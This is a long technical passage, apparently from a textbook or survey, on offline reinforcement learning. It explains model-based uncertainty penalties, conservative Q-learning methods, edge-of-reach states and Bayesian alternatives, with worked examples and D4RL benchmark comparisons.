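In the example of the robot in the divided room, λ can be too small or too large. The false route through the wall has a predicted return of 0.53, and the route through the door has 0.28. Suppose u is 0.01 at every familiar step and 0.5 at the fourth step of the false route, where the robot meets the wall. With the same discounting as before, the penalties add up to about 0.41λ for the false route and 0.075λ for the door route. If λ is below about 0.74, the planner still chooses the false route. If λ is above about 3.8, even the door route has a negative score, so the robot stands still. Multiplying the goal's reward by ten multiplies both limits by ten, so a λ that works for one reward function may fail for another.

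In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) found the same pattern when they trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They used the variance among five ensemble predictions as u. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policy earned high imagined rewards, but on the real dynamics it collided with things or couldn't walk. With λ at 2 or more, the robot often stood in place or made small, useless movements. The policy worked with λ at 1. Choosing λ by imagined reward alone would have favored the low values that failed, as with the temperature in the Doom experiment.

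Li and colleagues also trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from the physical robot (some 180,000 transitions) and ran it on the robot. To their knowledge, this was the first walking policy learned entirely offline through a world model and then used on hardware. All the recordings came from an expert policy and contained no falls, so the penalty helped by keeping the new policy near behaviour that already worked. In simulation, their method also beat MBPO, the original MOPO and a conservative value-based method on a robot arm, a humanoid and ANYmal D, with the clearest gains in walking.

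In these experiments the acceptable range for λ lay somewhere between 0.5 and 2, and the experimenters found it by trying the resulting policies. Engineers who have only recorded data can't do that. They can in principle estimate a new policy's performance from the data, but the simplest unbiased method, *importance sampling*, becomes impractical for long tasks. It gives more weight to recorded trips that the new policy would have been likely to produce. Jiang and Xie show that the amount of data needed can grow as C^H, where H is the number of steps and C is the largest ratio between the new policy's probability for an action and the old policy's. If the recorded robot chose between two actions at random and the new policy always picks the same one, C is 2. A 13-step task then gives a factor of 8,192, and a 100-step task about 10³⁰.

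Estimating returns with a critic can avoid this exponential growth, but only if certain assumptions about the critic and the coverage of the data hold. The engineer would then be using a second learned evaluation to choose the penalty that guards against errors in the first.

### Ending rollouts, changing the model and filtering

MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, uses a cut-off instead of MOPO's gradual penalty. When the ensemble's predictions disagree by more than a set threshold, the imagined rollout ends with a low reward. In the divided room, a threshold of 0.3 would end the rollout at the wall and leave the door route unpenalized, so the robot would have no incentive to stand still. Yu and colleagues argue for the gradual penalty because it lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states. However, a large enough imagined reward can outweigh a gradual penalty.

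Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, in *RAMBO-RL* (2022), avoid estimating uncertainty altogether. They alternate between training the policy to earn a high return in the world model and training the model to give that policy a low return. A second term in the model's loss prevents it from contradicting the recordings:

loss = λ × (value of the policy in the model) − (log-probability of the recorded transitions)

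Here λ is small, so the model's predictions mostly follow the recordings where they exist. The recordings at the door show the robot getting through, so the second term would penalize a model that predicted otherwise. There are no recordings at the wall, so the model can learn that the robot stops there.

This method can correct an error that a whole ensemble shares if the error concerns something missing from the data. In theory, if the set of models that fit the data closely enough contains the true environment, a policy's value in the worst of those models can't exceed its real value. In practice, the algorithm only approximates that worst case, using a fixed λ and a learned critic to judge which outcomes are bad. In *RAMBO-RL*'s experiments, the method outperformed earlier offline methods on D4RL.

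*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead discards doubtful rollouts after the model has generated them. The method records the typical ensemble disagreement at each step of a rollout, flags any state whose disagreement is well above that level, and drops the whole rollout if too large a share of its states are flagged. Comparing each state with the average for its step matters because disagreement normally grows with the length of a rollout. But if every rollout is wrong to a similar degree, none of them stands out.

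This agent learns online, so the method also adds disagreement to the reward to encourage exploration. In a simulated motorway driving task, after 100,000 training steps, the agent drove an average of 502 metres per episode, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, the world-model agent it is based on. Its reward was also higher, 476 against 375. Its crash intensity was worse, 3,064 against 2,449, although the two were about the same per metre driven. The agents differ in both exploration and filtering, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the filter contributed.

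### How good are neural uncertainty estimates?

All these methods except RAMBO depend on u being large where the model is badly wrong. In tests on ANYmal D, Li and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement closely followed prediction error as rollouts grew longer. This is encouraging, but training a policy is a harder test of the estimate than a recorded trajectory, because the optimiser favours places where the model overrates the outcome and u is small. It therefore selects for errors in the penalty as well as in the model.

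The worst case is an error that the whole ensemble shares. At the wall, u would then also be 0.01, and the penalty for the false route would be only 0.052λ, less than the 0.075λ for the door, because the false route is shorter. No value of λ would make the planner choose the door. Faulty recordings have a similar effect. On the Wall task, a penalty on disagreement among five models helped less than correcting the position labels. RAMBO wouldn't solve that problem either, because its loss keeps the model fitted to the recordings, including their errors.

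Li and colleagues' ensemble may be especially prone to shared errors because its five members are separate output layers on one shared network.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment. Only epistemic uncertainty means that the model may be wrong. MOPO's u is the noise level that a network predicts for its own output, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty. It can penalise an action with plenty of data just because the outcome varies, and it can miss an action for which five networks each predict little noise but different outcomes. The first of these faults might explain some of MOPO's poor result on expert Hopper data, where removing the penalty helped.

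According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), Yu and colleagues tried only that one measure, and Lu and colleagues later tested several others within MOPO. To see how much these measures can differ, suppose four networks predict that the robot will be at position 1 and a fifth predicts 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

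| Measure of uncertainty | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (as in MOPO) | 0.1 |
| Variance of the five predictions (as in Li and colleagues' method) | 0.64 |
| Standard deviation of the five predictions | 0.8 |
| Largest difference between two predictions | 2.0 |

With the same λ, the largest of these penalties is 20 times the smallest. The measures also grow at different rates. If the five predictions spread out twice as far, their standard deviation doubles and their variance quadruples, while MOPO's measure stays the same. An engineer who changes the measure therefore has to choose λ again, and no single λ makes two measures equivalent everywhere.

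### Does the theory favour pessimism?

Even perfect error bounds don't settle whether an agent should choose by the lower one. Xiao and colleagues studied this in the simplest offline problem, a single choice among k options with different amounts of data. They considered every rule that picks the option with the highest value of

average + α/√n

where n is the number of trials for that option. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic and a positive α makes it optimistic. With α = 0 the rule is *greedy*, meaning that it takes the highest average.

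A common way to compare such rules is by their largest expected loss over all possible problems, which is called *minimax* analysis. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can bring this loss below a constant times 1/√n, where n is the number of trials of the least-tried option. They also prove that pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules all come within a logarithmic factor of that limit if α stays within the usual confidence margin, so minimax analysis barely distinguishes them.

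The two options from the beginning show why. If B is really worth 0.9, an engineer who chose A because its lower bound was higher loses 0.3. If B is really worth 0.3 and had four lucky trials, an engineer who chose B for its higher average also loses 0.3. The worst-case loss depends mainly on the option with the least data, and no rule for choosing between the options can make up for the missing data.

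Comparing the rules problem by problem doesn't produce a winner either. Xiao and colleagues prove that any rule that does nearly as well as possible on one problem does arbitrarily worse, relative to what is achievable, on another. Pessimism works well when the data include many trials of at least one good option. Optimism works well when the data include many trials of all the bad options and few of the good ones, because the agent can then rule out the bad ones, while a pessimistic agent would pick one of them.

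One reason to prefer pessimism anyway is that its favourable case is much more common. Suppose m of the k options have plenty of data and the rest have one trial each, and chance decides which are which. Xiao and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule has a better guarantee than the optimistic one with a probability of at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

For two options, one of them well tested, this is 1/2. For ten options, five of them well tested, it is 99.6%. The calculation compares upper limits on the loss, which could be misleading, but their simulations of actual losses gave similar results. With two options, each rule did best half the time, and as the number of options grew, the share of problems where pessimism did best approached 100%. A planner compares thousands of plans, so pessimism should usually do best there. Real recordings also tend to come from people or policies that were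 trying to do well, so good options are more likely to have plenty of data.

Pessimism also has an advantage if we judge a rule's loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's value. The pessimistic rule's loss is always within a slowly growing factor of that difficulty. Greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit, because they can choose a poorly tested bad option even when the data on the best option are excellent. This reconciles the result with Jin and colleagues' proof that pessimism is close to optimal, since they divide the loss by the uncertainty along the best policy's path.

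That standard favours pessimism partly because it is defined to allow large losses whenever the best option has little data. Whether it is the right standard depends on the use. A hospital that already has a well-documented treatment would probably accept missing a better one to avoid a harmful one. But if every recorded treatment has failed, a pessimistic method would keep recommending one of them.

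## How do conservative methods learn values from fixed data?

An uncertainty penalty requires an estimate of how wrong the critic may be about each action, and neural networks estimate this poorly. Many offline algorithms instead rely on whether the action appears in the data, which is easier to check.

The earlier example with one state and two actions shows how these methods differ. Both actions are worth 0 and lead back to the same state, but the data contain only action a, and the network's estimate for b is 0.1 higher than its estimate for a. In ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, this gap produces an error of 9.9 in Q(a), because every target uses the estimate for b.

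### Keeping the policy near the data

The most direct fix is to keep action b out of the target. BCQ does this by training a generative model to imitate the recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced it along with the idea of extrapolation error. In each state, the algorithm samples n actions from the model, adjusts each by at most Φ using a second network, and picks the one the critic rates highest. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ is plain imitation, and as both grow it approaches Q-learning. In the example, the model only generates a, so the target is 0.99 × Q(a) and Q(a) shrinks to 0. Action b keeps its inflated value, but the algorithm never uses it.

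Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in deterministic problems with finitely many states and actions, a tabular version of BCQ does at least as well as the policy that produced the data. The neural version matched or beat that policy in all their tests. It did much better in one test where the policy was an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found that when a single policy produced all the data, the offline methods of 2019 failed to improve on it.

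Kumar and colleagues, who traced the instability of offline critics to bootstrapping, consider BCQ's constraint too strict because it ties the policy to how often each action appears in the data. If the robot that collected the data chose at random among ten actions, one of which is good, a policy that matches those frequencies takes the good action 10% of the time, even if the data clearly show which one it is. Their method, BEAR, only requires that the policy's actions have a reasonable probability in the data, so the policy can take the good action every time. Their error bound shows that a looser constraint allows better policies but also more error from actions with little data.

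Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest change that would make an ordinary algorithm work offline. Their method, TD3+BC, rescales the state inputs and trains TD3's actor to maximise

λQ(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where π(s) is the actor's action and a is the recorded one. Let action a be the number 0 and action b the number 1, with the critic's rating rising in a straight line between them. The actor then settles at 0.05λ. With λ = 2, it moves a tenth of the way towards b, the target contains a tenth of the error, and Q(a) levels off at 0.99 instead of 9.9. The penalty reduces the overestimation but doesn't remove it.

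### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

*Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, changes the critic instead of the policy. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train it to minimise the average over the data of

α × [log Σ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)] + ½ × (Q(s,a) − target)²

where a is the recorded action and the sum runs over every possible action a′. The logarithm is a smooth version of the highest Q in the state, so reducing it mainly lowers the actions that the critic rates highest. The next term raises the recorded action, and the last is the usual Bellman error.

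Suppose training can adjust Q(a) and Q(b) separately. With α = 1 and a step size of 0.1, a single step on the bracketed terms lowers Q(b) from 0.1 to about 0.048 and raises Q(a) from 0 to about 0.052, so Q(a) is now higher. Later steps shrink as the gap widens, but no data on b counteract them, so Q(b) keeps falling.

The best-known theorem about CQL covers the policy's average value, not the value of each action. If α is large enough, then with high probability the critic's average over the policy's actions is no higher than the policy's true value in any recorded state. To see the difference, suppose instead that both actions end the task with a reward of 0, that the data contain b in 20% of cases, and that the policy chooses a and b equally often. In the version of CQL that the theorem covers, each update shifts an action's target by

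−α × (policy's share / data's share − 1).

With α = 1, the critic's value is 0.375 too high for a and 1.5 too low for b, and its average for the policy is about 0.56 too low. If both actions led back to the same state, as in the original example, the shortfall would build up over successive updates until the average was about 56 too low and even the value for a was about 55 too low. Leaving out the term that raises recorded actions gives a lower bound for every action, but makes the values much lower.

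The derivation assumes that every action has a nonzero probability in the data. An action with a share of 0, like b in the original example, would make the formula divide by zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the actions that cause the most trouble. Kumar and colleagues also leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

They did test the bound on three Hopper datasets by subtracting each policy's actual return from the return its critic predicted.

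| Hopper data | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| medium-replay | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| medium | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

Both versions of CQL underestimated on every dataset, and the other methods overestimated on every one.

### Learning only from recorded actions

An algorithm can avoid evaluating unrecorded actions by using the recorded next action in its target. However, it then learns the value of the policy that collected the data, including the effects of that policy's mistakes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced IQL, which estimates the value of the best recorded action instead. IQL trains another network, V(s), on the Q-values of the recorded actions in each state. It uses *expectile regression*, which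 multiplies the squared error by τ when Q is above V and by 1 − τ when Q is below V.

With τ = 0.5, V is the average Q of the recorded actions. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state have a Q of 10 and half have a Q of 0. The best-fitting V satisfies τ(10 − V) = (1 − τ)V, so V = 10τ. With τ = 0.9, V is 9, close to the value of the better action. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q among the recorded actions, but if the good action is rare, τ must be much higher for V to get close to its Q.

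| Share of recordings with the good action | V at τ = 0.5 | V at τ = 0.7 | V at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The critic's target is then r + γV(s′). IQL uses two networks because a high target can also come from luck. If a single action returned 10 or 0 with equal probability, applying the expectile directly to the targets would value it at 9, though its average return is 5. IQL therefore trains Q to average over outcomes and applies the expectile only over actions, when training V. Finally, it trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q is well above V.

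In the one-state example, V equals Q(a) and the target is 0.99 × Q(a), so the value shrinks to 0. Q(b) may still be too high, which matters if something later uses the critic to search for high-value actions. Zhou and colleagues used an IQL critic in their experiments, where following the critic's gradient at unfinished actions exploited its errors.

Kostrikov and colleagues use a U-shaped maze to illustrate the advantage of IQL over evaluating the recorded policy. The data contained one good route and 99 random walks. Evaluating the recorded policy gave values that fell to nearly zero a short distance from the goal, while IQL with τ = 0.95 gave values close to the optimal ones.

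### Taking the lowest of many critics

TD3 uses the lower of two critics' values. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, found that simply using many more critics worked well offline. If the critics' values for an action are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average about 0.56σ below the mean with two critics and 1.54σ below it with ten. The highest value exceeds the mean by the same amounts in the optimizer's curse.

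Suppose all the critics give a the same value, while their values for b average 0.1 higher, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1. On average, the lowest of two critics' values for b is still 0.044 above the value for a, but the lowest of ten is 0.054 below it. If σ is only 0.03, even 1,000 critics aren't quite enough to bring b below a. The need for so many critics when their values differ little may explain why the lowest of 20 overestimated so badly in the CQL experiment. An and colleagues needed 500 critics on the same Hopper medium task.

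"Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble" found that large ensembles were necessary because the critics' gradients tended to line up. Critics that agree on the value of a recorded action and have similar gradients there will also agree on nearby actions, so using the lowest of their values hardly penalises those actions. The paper's improved method, EDAC, adds a training term that pushes the gradients apart, and needs about a tenth as many critics. Unlike methods that only check whether an action is in the data, EDAC lets the agent choose an unrecorded action if all the critics give it a high value.

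### How the methods compared on D4RL

Kostrikov and colleagues compared several of these methods in 2021. The table shows each method's average normalised scores over nine locomotion datasets and six datasets from AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze.

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all the data | 51.9 | 16.7 |
| Imitation of the best tenth | 74.0 | 22.4 |
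| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 |

The methods scored similarly on the locomotion tasks. Copying the best tenth of the recordings came within four points of CQL, because these datasets contain many good runs. Methods that learn values over many steps did far better than the others in the larger mazes, where the data contains few or no complete good routes and an agent has to join pieces of different recordings. IQL trained in 20 minutes, compared with 80 for CQL.

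Differences of a few points mean little here, because implementation details can matter more. When Fujimoto and Gu removed CQL's minor adjustments, such as a period of imitation before the main training, its performance dropped sharply on many tasks. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), leaving out reward normalisation cut IQL's total return by 17.2%, and setting τ too high cut it by 16.2%. An engineer with only a fixed dataset can't test such settings in the real environment.

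Offline policies are also less reliable than their average scores suggest. When Fujimoto and Gu ran a finished offline policy ten times, its worst run was often far below its average, and scores varied widely between checkpoints near the end of training. TD3+BC had both problems, while policies trained online were much steadier.

### What conservatism costs

Conservative methods tend to suppress good actions that are rare in the data. Kumar and colleagues show that CQL with values in a table is equivalent to maximising the return in the recorded data minus a penalty for departing from the recorded action frequencies. For a policy that always takes the same action, the penalty per step is α(1/p − 1), where p is that action's share of the data. The penalty is 0.25α if p is 80% and 19α if p is 5%.

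This penalty depends on an action's share of the recordings in a state, not on the number of times it appears. At a given α, an action with a 5% share gets the same penalty whether it has 5 examples out of 100 or 50,000 out of a million, although 50,000 examples are plenty to judge it by. A penalty proportional to 1/√N, where N is the action's number of examples, would be 100 times smaller in the second case. The theory allows a smaller α as data accumulate, but the engineer has to make that adjustment.

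Bad data can limit the policy's performance even when good data are present. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained CQL on mixtures of random and expert behaviour, and its performance fell as the random share rose. But CQL can tolerate some bad data. On D4RL's mixture of random and expert Hopper data, it scored 110.5, while imitation scored 10.1.

Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* that CQL lowers values even where the critic can judge actions accurately, while IQL gives up any chance of generalising beyond the data. Neural networks are usually better at filling in between examples than at extending beyond them, so their method lowers only the values of actions beyond a set distance from the recorded ones. For linear problems, they prove that no value is more than ε too high, assuming that errors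 near the data are at most ε. That assumption fails if an action close to a recorded one is overrated by more than ε.

### When online training begins

Values that are too low can also cause harm later if the agent goes on to practise in the real environment. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto et al., 2023) found that agents trained with CQL often got worse when they started practising and had to relearn what they already knew.

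Suppose the best recorded action is worth 10 but CQL estimates its value at −20. During practice the agent tries a poor action and finds that it is worth −5. The poor action now looks better than the good one, so the agent switches to it. The agent will eventually correct both values, but it performs badly in the meantime.

*Cal-QL* limits how far the conservative term can push values down. It replaces Q(s,a), in the part of the loss that lowers values, with the larger of Q(s,a) and the estimated return of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the data. If that policy earned 8 on average, the conservative term does not push down values already below 8. A good action's value then stays near 8 or above, and a real return of −5 no longer looks attractive by comparison.

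Results from Kostrikov and colleagues are consistent with this diagnosis, although they don't test it. After a million steps of online training, CQL's score fell from 23.0 to 0 on one medium-sized maze and from 31.2 to 9.9 on a task where a robot hand turns a pen, but it rose from 31.1 to 99.4 on a simpler maze. IQL improved on all nine tasks.

Cal-QL doesn't make a critic safe to search, as the kitchen and maze experiments by Mark and colleagues showed.

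### Larger datasets and more flexible policies

Current research has largely moved on to harder tasks. Zhou and colleagues use OGBench, a benchmark that includes simulated robot arms stacking cubes and solving button puzzles. They report that performance on its standard datasets of 1 to 3 million transitions is already saturated for methods that use *action chunking*, in which the policy outputs several actions at once. They therefore train on 100 million transitions for most tasks and a billion for two of the hardest.

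Action chunking shortens the chain of value updates. In the one-state example, if each update covers five steps and the network still overrates the alternative by 0.1, the discount per update is 0.99⁵, about 0.951, and Q(a) levels off at 1.9 instead of 9.9. But a chunk of five actions has five times as many numbers as a single action, so the data cover a smaller fraction of the chunks that a search could try.

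*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park et al., 2025) identified long horizons as the main obstacle to improving with more data. When existing offline methods were trained on datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size, many stopped improving well below the best possible performance. Methods that shortened the horizon gained much more from the extra data.

Many policies are now *diffusion* or *flow* models, like the one Zhou and colleagues used. These models can represent two separate good actions without averaging them. IQL is still a common way to train the critic. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), a paper on flow policies, presents IQL's expectile loss as background and gives 0.7 as the typical τ.

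Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) refine the older methods in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They keep the usual policy but train with slightly different actions, moving each one a short distance in the direction that most increases a lower bound on its value. This bound is the average of two critics' values minus half the difference between them, which equals the lower of the two values, as in TD3. The method can therefore still move towards an action whose value both critics overestimate. The distance shrinks to zero during training.

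| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| TD3+BC with the auxiliary policy | 78.1 | 73.9 |
| Diffusion policy | 87.9 | 69.6 |
| Diffusion policy with the auxiliary policy | 90.1 | 79.7 |

These figures are averages across individual D4RL datasets. On locomotion, switching to a diffusion policy helped far more than adding pessimism. On NeoRL-2, a set of seven tasks with realistic complications such as delays, the auxiliary policy raised TD3+BC's average only from 64.1 to 66.5, and one task accounted for most of that gain.

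### When the critic is not the bottleneck

More accurate values don't always lead to better behaviour. On HalfCheetah with medium data, the auxiliary policy of Zhang and colleagues cut the critic's error from 133 to 17, but the score fell slightly, from 48.3 to 46.4. On the large maze with a fixed goal, it also cut the error, from 111 to 64, and the score rose from 0.2 to 65.2.

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park and colleagues (2024) combined several ways of learning values with several ways of extracting a policy from them, and varied the amount of data for each stage. The choice of extraction method often affected performance more than the choice of value-learning method. Weighted imitation, which IQL uses, often did worse than following the critic's gradient while staying near the data, as TD3+BC does. Weighted imitation only changes how much each recorded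 action counts, while following the gradient can produce better actions than those recorded.

The results of Zhou and colleagues fit this, because success rates varied widely among methods that used the same critic in different ways. The critic still mattered, because their own method, QGF, did much better with a critic trained on the policy's own actions. Growing the networks from 0.8 million to 3.2 million parameters nearly quadrupled QGF's success rate on one set of tasks but did not help a method that trains its policy against the critic. Both methods overfitted at 12.7 million parameters.

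Park and colleagues (2024) found that performance is also limited by how well the policy generalises to new states. Conservative methods control which actions the agent takes in recorded states, but small mistakes lead a deployed agent into states missing from the dataset. In their experiments, a policy's accuracy in the states it reached after deployment predicted its performance better than its accuracy on the dataset did. They recommend collecting data that cover more states, even if the recorded behaviour is worse. They also improved some policies by continuing to train them on the states encountered during deployment.

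## Is model error the real cause, and is pessimism needed?

Offline agents usually do much better with MOPO's penalty, which lowers the imagined reward wherever the world model may be wrong. This suggests that the model's errors were holding them back, but the penalty may help for another reason. When researchers gave such an agent a model with no errors, it often did far worse. Other researchers removed the penalty and changed the rest of the method, and performance fell only slightly on average.

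### An agent with a perfect model

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned world model with the simulator's true dynamics and changed nothing else in the algorithm. They started from MOBILE, a successor to MOPO with some of the best D4RL scores at the time. Both methods base their penalty on the ensemble's uncertainty, which is zero when the true dynamics are used, so the penalty is also zero. Every method of this kind then becomes the same procedure, which trains a policy on short imagined rollouts from recorded states, as MBPO does.

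| Data | Learned model, with penalty | True dynamics, penalty 0 |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

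Two of the HalfCheetah scores hardly moved, but five of the six scores for Hopper and Walker2d fell below 20.

Replacing the learned model with a perfect one removes both the model's errors and the penalty, so the errors may still do some harm of their own. But an agent that fails in a perfect model must have another problem, which the penalty had evidently been limiting.

### States at the edge of reach

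When the true dynamics replace the learned model, the main remaining difference from ordinary online training is rollout length. The tasks last up to 1,000 steps, while methods like MOPO typically use rollouts of one to five steps.

For example, an agent might move through four states in order, A, B, C and D, advancing one state per action. If the recordings contain A and B, and every rollout lasts two steps, one rollout goes from A to B to C and another from B to C to D. Each step updates the value of the state where it starts, using the value of the state where it ends, so the two rollouts update A, B and C. Stopping the first rollout at C does no harm because the second continues from there. D appears only at the end of a rollout, so no update ever corrects its value, even though that value enters the target for C and, through C, affects B and A.

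Sims and colleagues call D an *edge-of-reach* state, which a rollout can reach at its last step but no policy can reach earlier. If every reward is 0, the network's value for D is 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, then C gets a value of 9.9, B about 9.8 and A about 9.7. A neural network can make these errors worse, because raising the value of C usually raises the value of D as well. The same loop occurred in the example with one state and two actions, where a gap of 2% was enough to make the values grow without limit.

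More imagined data doesn't help, because each rollout stops when it reaches D, so the agent never learns what would happen next. An agent that could also act in the real environment might eventually visit D, and later rollouts could then start from there.

### How strong is the evidence?

Sims and colleagues tested their explanation on a simple task in which an agent moves around a plane. Rollouts started inside a central square and stopped after 10 steps, although the full task took 30. The agent improved for about 25 rounds of training. It then began to aim for places it had never visited, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states. Its value estimates exploded, and the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge. When they inserted the correct values only at the edge-of-reach states, which meant correcting 0.4% of the states over the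 whole of training, the agent learned the task.

The evidence from D4RL is less direct. With a learned model and no penalty, the critic's values rose above 10¹⁰. At a discount factor of 0.99, a return can't exceed 100 times the largest reward, so returns that high would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step. But the rewards the agent collected in the model stayed below 10. On the three datasets Sims and colleagues checked, they averaged between 2.4 and 4.9, no higher than under the true dynamics.

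This rules out a model that invents enormous rewards. It doesn't rule out one that invents states, which could then have arbitrary values.

If model errors weren't the main problem, something else must explain why the penalty worked. Sims and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the model is higher far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so the penalty lowers their values by accident. On three datasets, they found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among an ensemble of critics, which is large at edge-of-reach states. These correlations are modest, since even 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

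The explanation also does not fully explain the pattern in the scores. The problem should be worse when the data cover fewer states, and Hopper's results fit this, since its score fell least on the more varied medium-replay dataset. But Walker2d lost more than 90% of its score on all three datasets.

### Moving the pessimism to the critic

The paper's remedy is *Reach-Aware Value Learning*, or RAVL. It drops the penalty on the model, trains ten critics (30 for one dataset) and uses their lowest value in every target. It also adds a term from EDAC that makes the critics' gradients differ. Since no update sets the value of D, the critics disagree about it, and their lowest estimate is unlikely to be too high.

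RAVL restricts the agent less than EDAC does, although both use the lowest of many critics' value estimates. EDAC's critics train on recorded actions, so their estimates tend to differ for any action far from those. RAVL's critics train on actions that the current policy chooses in imagined rollouts, so their estimates differ mainly for states where rollouts stop.

With the true dynamics, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets. With a learned model, it scored close to MOBILE on most of them. So an agent doesn't need a penalty for model error on these tasks, although RAVL is still pessimistic.

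Sims and colleagues note that their conclusion may not hold for every task. Edge-of-reach states dominate on the main D4RL tasks because models there are already very accurate over short rollouts, but elsewhere model error and edge-of-reach states could occur together. One of their experiments suggests this. On tasks with camera images, they kept a penalty for model uncertainty alongside the multiple critics because it improved performance.

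### Values taken from impossible states

A model error and an untrained value can also do damage together. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) studies this in *Dyna*, an older family of online methods that includes MBPO. A Dyna agent updates its values from both real steps and steps simulated in a learned model.

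Their test case, Borderworld, is a grid with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent can't enter. Like the robot's model at the wall, a network trained on the grid may predict that an agent beside the border can step into it. The agent then updates the value of the real square beside the border towards the value of a border square it can never reach. Aminmansour and colleagues call the border square's value *hallucinated*. That value depends on how the critic was initialised and how it generalises, and real experience can't correct it directly.

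In a controlled test, they added this error to an otherwise perfect model and set all initial values to 1, which made the border look attractive. They compared versions of Dyna that differ in whether the model runs forwards or backwards and in how many steps each update spans. The versions that moved the values of real states towards those of imagined states learned a little and then stalled, because their agents kept heading for the border.

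The proposed version starts from a real state and runs the model backwards to generate states that could have come before it. It then updates the values of those imagined states towards the value of the real one. If an imagined state is impossible, its value changes, but no real state's value is updated from it. This version learned to reach the goal.

Borderworld is designed to produce the failure, so the researchers also tested models learned from 100,000 recorded steps on three standard tasks. On Catcher and Puddleworld, all three of the main versions that update towards imagined states did worse than Q-learning without a model. On Cartpole, most versions did better than Q-learning. The backward method was the best of the main versions on all three tasks, although part of its advantage may come from spreading information about rewards to earlier states more quickly.

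Continuing to train the model while the agent acted didn't remove the problem. An agent tends to visit parts of the environment where hallucinated values are too high, and the data it collects there may correct the model, but it avoids parts where they are too low, so those errors can persist.

In Borderworld, either a correct model or a correct value for the border squares would have prevented the failure, so it makes little sense to blame only the model or only the value. The edge-of-reach problem is different because D is a real state, and a better model would not make its value any less arbitrary.

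### Averaging over plausible models

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, go further than RAVL and take pessimism out of the objective. Many models of the environment may fit the same recordings. A fully pessimistic agent picks the policy with the best return in the worst of these models. Their method, NEUBAY, instead picks the policy with the best average return across them:

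pessimistic: maximise over π the lowest J(π, m) of any plausible model m

Bayesian: maximise over π the average J(π, m) over plausible models m

The policy also has a memory, so it can work out after deployment which of the models resembles the real environment.

Two slot machines, or "arms", illustrate the difference. Each pull pays 1 or 0, and an episode lasts 100 pulls. The recordings contain only arm 0, which pays half the time. The models in an ensemble trained on these recordings make similar predictions for arm 0 but different ones for arm 1, where uncertainty is about ten times as high. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, an agent always pulls arm 0, whatever arm 1 really pays. The Bayesian agent has trained in some models where arm 1 is better and others where it is worse, so it learns to try arm 1 briefly and then stay with the better arm.

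Suppose five pulls are enough to tell the arms apart. If arm 1 gives a reward 10% of the time, the Bayesian agent earns about 48 in an episode, while the pessimistic agent earns 50. If it gives a reward 90% of the time, the Bayesian agent earns about 90 and the pessimistic agent still earns 50.

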